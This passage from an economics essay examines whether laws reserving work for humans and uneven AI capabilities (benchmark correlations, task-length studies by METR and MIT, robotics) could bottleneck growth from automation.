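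Britain has also loosened a rule, with a 2025 law that replaced its version of Article 22. The law allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided that people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

New restrictions clearly outnumber waivers. Illinois passed its therapy law unanimously, and the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), quoted the social workers' association calling it a win for "professional integrity". California's trade unions sponsored the dismissal law over the Chamber of Commerce's objections, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* reports that pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care.

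But the number of laws is a poor guide to how much work they reserve for people. Newsom vetoed a broader version of the dismissal bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even harmless tools. The version he signed no longer covers hiring, promotion or job assignments. Deciding whom to fire takes a tiny share of the economy's working time, and most employers already have a person do it.

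Governments seem readier to relax a rule when mistakes are mild or show up quickly and the saving is obvious. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, plus about $50 for custom-mixed medicines, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300, and the likely harm from a wrong cream is a rash. A second pilot adds little to each passenger's fare, and regulators don't want to risk a crash by removing one who turns out to be necessary. Rules can also survive simply because they cost little. Oregon required attendants to pump drivers' petrol from 1951 until 2023, decades after self-service had become normal in most other states.

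That pattern supports Erdil and Besiroglu's argument in the long run, since the cost of a mandate rises as everything around it is automated. It supports their argument less over a decade or two, because a delay is enough for the bottleneck argument to hold, and they concede that long delays are possible.

### How much of the economy these rules cover

A little over a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence, according to surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure overstates the share of work that the law reserves for people, because the law lets a machine do a therapist's billing or write a lawyer's first draft. It also leaves out rules that don't depend on a licence, such as California's rules on dismissals. If the law reserved a third of what licensed workers do, which is only a guess, about 7 percent of all work would have to stay with people.

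The CES formula shows what different shares would mean if machines became infinitely productive at everything else. With σ at 0.3, the limits are as follows:

| Share of tasks reserved by law | Output if displaced workers stay put | Output if all move to the reserved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 7% | 3.1 times | 45 times |
| 2% | 5.3 times | 267 times |

In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, people keep a tenth of tasks, σ is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold. This assumes that all displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks. The assumption is wrong for tasks that the law reserves for licensed people, because a displaced bookkeeper would need years of training and an examination to become a doctor or a pilot. If nobody moved, output in their example would rise tenfold.

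Licensing therefore creates a bottleneck in two ways, because it reserves the task for humans and limits which humans may do it. Governments could relieve the bottleneck without giving machines the final decision by training more people, letting less qualified people do part of the work, or requiring less checking. If everything else were automated, total output would rise in proportion to the number of cases each licensed person could handle. Checking one case in ten instead of every case would raise that number tenfold.

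## Whether the remaining tasks will be automated together

Even if governments dropped every rule that reserves work for people, people would still have to do the tasks that machines could not. How long those tasks held back output would depend on whether machines became able to do them at about the same time or one after another.

Suppose a product needs 20 tasks, and machines have a 90 percent chance of being able to do each of them by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that machines can do all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If machines can do either all of the tasks or none, the probability is 90 percent. Machines can do 18 of the 20 tasks on average in both cases, so a forecast of the average share would be the same for both.

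Real tasks are probably somewhere in between. The table assumes that each task faces two obstacles, one shared by all the tasks and one specific to it.

| Correlation between any two tasks | Chance that machines can do all 20 | Chance that machines can do all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 33% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

Even a high correlation between tasks does little to raise the chance of full automation when there are many of them, because each task still has its own obstacle. The chance is much higher if the only obstacles are a few that all the tasks share. If three missing abilities hold back every task, and each ability has an independent 90 percent chance of being developed, the chance of full automation is 73 percent, whether the product needs 20 tasks or 2,000.

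Correlation also affects the length of the delay. Suppose the date at which machines master each task follows a bell curve centered on 2040, with a standard deviation of ten years. The last of 20 tasks is then automated in about 2059 on average if the dates are independent, and in about 2050 if their correlation is 0.7. This difference matters because the largest gains in output come when the last tasks are automated.

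### Correlations between models

Most of the available data compare AI models with one another, which answers a slightly different question. Imagine three successive models with these scores:

| Model | Coding test | Nursing test |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 60% | 1% |
| Middle | 75% | 2% |
| Newest | 90% | 3% |

A model that is better at coding is always better at nursing, so the correlation across models is perfect. Yet the newest model can do most of the coding and almost none of the nursing. Correlations across models show whether progress at one task usually comes with progress at another. To find out whether bottlenecks remain, researchers have to compare one model's abilities across tasks.

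Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding.

These figures are high partly because the models were released years apart. METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models from the same year, scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points within a year, and the average score on each rises by 10 points a year. The correlation between the two skills would then be 0.5 in data from two consecutive years and 0.94 in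 data from seven.

If every skill keeps improving, the weak ones will eventually become good enough, whatever explains the shared upward trend. But the explanation affects how confidently anyone can extend the trend to tasks that no benchmark covers.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses two possible reasons why models that do well at one task tend to do well at others. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but AI companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The bottleneck argument is much stronger in a contingent world, since a task that no company pays to improve can stay a bottleneck indefinitely.

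The essay uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at long computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and maths. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

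### Whether AI models are becoming more specialised

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same method to five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. Among 19 models with complete data, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. With the upward trend over time removed, it accounted for 77 percent. All ten pairs of tests were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71, so the tests do not agree only because old models are being compared with new ones.

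He also found that the first component's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 percent for those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise instead of following the same recipe. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. His tests did not confirm a second component in either period.

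Krakauer goes further and argues that models now gain some abilities partly at the expense of others, because seven of the ten correlations turn negative once he removes the first component. But most of this effect comes from the removal itself. If five tests have nearly equal weights on the first component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and his average is −0.24.

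### Gaps within a single model

Comparing a model's different abilities requires a common scale, and human performance is the obvious one to use. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places models alongside nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. The index predicted scores far better with four separate abilities than with one.

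By its estimates, leading models had passed every human level in scientific knowledge and reasoning by August 2026, although those tests mostly reward broad recall. They had just reached the level of a skilled generalist in long computer tasks and were on course to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. They had probably passed the average person in abstract puzzles, but not the experts, and would overtake the top performers in mid-2028. Models have beaten the human scores in science since 2023, so the dates for these three abilities span about five years.

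These dates are uncertain because the researchers had only 6 percent of the possible scores, and four of their ten runs placed the human levels differently. The index also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one on the same test. A version closer to the bottleneck argument, in which each test requires all the abilities at once, did not converge on an answer.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the same lab, finds no sign that any ability has stopped improving. It uses 16,108 questions, which a language model rated from 0 to 5 for how much they demand of each ability. The 21 models improved on every dimension, and the best models now exceed level 5 on all 18. For most kinds of knowledge, level 5 means graduate education. The post concludes that even if AI stays uneven, its weakest abilities are on track to overtake the best humans.

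The post calls this only mild evidence, because every question was text-only and the models had no tools. The scoring also hides some gaps. Suppose a question requires level 4 in maths and level 3 in biology, and a model fails it because it knows no biology. The failure lowers the model's maths score and leaves its biology score unchanged.

### Thousands of written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest evidence on ordinary work. It examines whether AI masters tasks abruptly, one narrow set after another, or improves gradually at all of them. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples for 6,648 of these tasks.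 Workers experienced in each occupation then gave more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models, without being told that AI had written the answers.

The workers judged 60 percent of the answers good enough to use without any edits. About 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. Success rates ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. (The latter covers written work such as service reports, not the repairs.)

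Newer models did better by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and in almost every group of occupations. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If this continues, models will succeed at most of the tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. The range is 85 to 96 percent for work as good as an average worker's, and 78 to 91 percent for work of higher quality.

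This is good evidence that AI improves at different written tasks at the same time, but its progress toward perfection on them is slow. If a piece of work needs ten such tasks and failures are independent, an AI that succeeds at each task 88 percent of the time will get all ten right only 28 percent of the time. With a 97 percent success rate, it will get all ten right 74 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success rates at average quality around 2035. They call this estimate aggressive because it assumes that AI will keep improving as fast as in recent years.

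### How success falls with the length of a task

METR's earlier research found that longer tasks were much harder for AI. To compare the two sets of results, Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to both. In their own data, a task that takes a person ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.27. In METR's data the fall is 1.08. Starting from a success rate of 60 percent, these slopes give:

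| Length of the task | MIT's slope | METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |

On METR's steep curve, models can go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at long tasks within a short time, while their success on short tasks barely changes because it was already high. Machines would then take over work roughly in order of length, shortest tasks first. On MIT's flat curve, success rates rise at all lengths at once, and models don't suddenly become reliable at any group of tasks.

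The flat curve also explains why, in the MIT results, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months even though the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. On a curve this flat, raising the success rate from 60 to 62 percent is enough to double the length. The failure rate is more useful for predicting when the last human checks will become unnecessary.

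Mertens and colleagues think the slopes differ mainly because METR used software and research tasks with definite answers. The way they prepared their own examples may also have contributed. Each example had to fit into about 150 words and include everything the model needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words. They point out that the limit on answers should have hurt long tasks most and made the curve steeper. But a 150-word example leaves out most of what often makes a week-long job hard, such as missing information, other people changing their minds, and early mistakes that go unnoticed.

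METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

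The same update found large gaps in the models' abilities. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for bottlenecks because they show that the best models can complete a week of programming and still fail at a much shorter task that requires judgment.

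### A few missing abilities

Many of the tasks that AI cannot do may share a few causes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the main obstacle to using language models as employees was that they do not learn on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, gets feedback and is much more useful six months later, while a model starts each conversation with the same skills. Patel expected AI's economic value to jump suddenly once researchers solved this problem. Others see poor reliability or dexterity as a similarly important obstacle.

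How much one advance releases depends on what else each task needs. The table gives a rough guess for four tasks.

| Task | Learning on the job | Reliability | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a long-standing client | Needed | – | – |
| Running a company's accounts | Needed | Needed | – |
| Rewiring a renovated building | – | Needed | Needed |
| Caring for a patient with dementia | Needed | Needed | Needed |

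If machines gain the abilities from left to right, they can take over the client work, then the accounts, then the other two tasks at once. If they gain dexterity first, they can't take over any of the tasks, so even a very dexterous robot seems to have little economic value. The next advance might then let machines take over several tasks. Slow automation so far is therefore weak evidence that the remaining tasks will be automated slowly.

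Some evidence suggests that AI models can lack an important ability altogether. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides intelligence into ten abilities and gives GPT-4 a total score of 27 percent, with zeros for four of them, including long-term memory storage, which it defines as the capability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that GPT-5, released more than two years later, also scored zero on all three parts of that ability, despite rapid progress in other areas. Newer models may do better, and AI products can now save notes between conversations, though reading old notes is not the same as improving with practice.

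*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also shows that an average can hide very low scores. On working memory, GPT-5 scored 100 for text, 50 for combining different kinds of input, 25 for images and 0 for sound. The ordinary average is 43.8. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores as Zeira's production function multiplies tasks, is only 1.9, even after the zero is replaced by a tiny positive number.

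Judgment may be another shared obstacle because of how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Newsroom America explains that this has worked well in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Hiring, negotiating and editing have the same problem. A method that let models learn from such work could improve their performance on all these tasks together.

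Reliability is less likely to be a single ability. An accounting system may fail because it misreads scanned invoices, and a legal one because it invents precedents, and fixing the first fault would not fix the second. If most failures are like this, companies would have to remove them one task at a time, and the human share of tasks would shrink slowly towards zero, as in some of the growth models. Learning on the job would help, since a system could then correct its own mistakes without a separate research project for each.

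### Moravec's paradox and robots

Physical work is the strongest reason to expect tasks to become automatable at different times. Perception and movement are harder for machines than logic, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that evolution explains this pattern. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it.

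Language models have sharpened the contrast. They were trained on an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists for physical skills such as knowing how hard to grip a wet glass. Better reasoning helps a robot plan but supplies little of this missing data.

Moravec's paradox may, however, partly reflect which tasks researchers study. They pay most attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Tasks that are easy for both soon stop being research problems, and many that are hard for both get little attention until someone solves them. Among the tasks researchers study, human and machine difficulty would therefore seem inversely related even if they were unrelated across all tasks. The paradox describes a real gap in what today's robots can do, but it can't be used to predict how long the gap will last.

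Robots have begun to transfer skills from one place to another. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that lets a robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. After training in about 100 places, it did almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is consistent with a general ability, and it suggests that developers need not train robots separately for each new building.

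Transfer between tasks looked much weaker. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, teams competed to make a simulated robot do 50 household activities, and the winner scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished activities. Both results are more than a year old, and robots have probably improved since. Driverless taxis are more mature, but progress in driving has not led to a machine that can carry a passenger's luggage upstairs. Physical work may therefore present many separate obstacles to automation, although a general-purpose robot could still remove most of them.

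The MIT study gives a rough idea of how much would remain if only written work became automatable. GPT-4's screening kept 63 percent of the tasks on the Department of Labor's list, and many of the excluded tasks were physical. With all tasks equally important and σ at 0.3, infinitely productive machines in the 63 percent would raise output to about 1.5 times its current level if nobody changed tasks, and to about 4 times if all displaced workers moved to the remaining 37 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the tasks that passed the screening also have a physical part.

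### Tasks that are easy to test

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that researchers could test cheaply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) lists other ways in which METR acknowledges that its original tasks differ from real work: a computer scored all of them, none involved other people or AI agents, and few penalized a single mistake.

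This selection probably makes progress on different tasks look more correlated than it is. If reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, the tasks in benchmarks are also the easiest for companies to train their models on. Models would improve at these tasks together even if they hardly improved at the rest of the economy's tasks.

Benchmark designers also tend to match a test's difficulty to the models' abilities, because a test that every model completely fails or completely passes can't rank them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that different measures may share trends for this reason. For example, Epoch AI's index and METR's task lengths both appeared to accelerate in 2024, but the post suggests that a common flaw in measurement could explain this, in which case the two would not confirm each other.

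Data from inside companies avoid some of these problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But this evidence comes from research at AI companies, where staff may give AI harder work as it improves. An 80 percent threshold also always gives shorter tasks than the 50 percent threshold in METR's best-known chart.

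Epoch AI suggests a more direct test of whether progress spreads to neglected tasks. Researchers would check whether scores rise along with general capability on a benchmark for an unusual ability that no company has trained its models on. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for a model. Companies could run the test by leaving one kind of task out of training and measuring how much the next model improves at it anyway.
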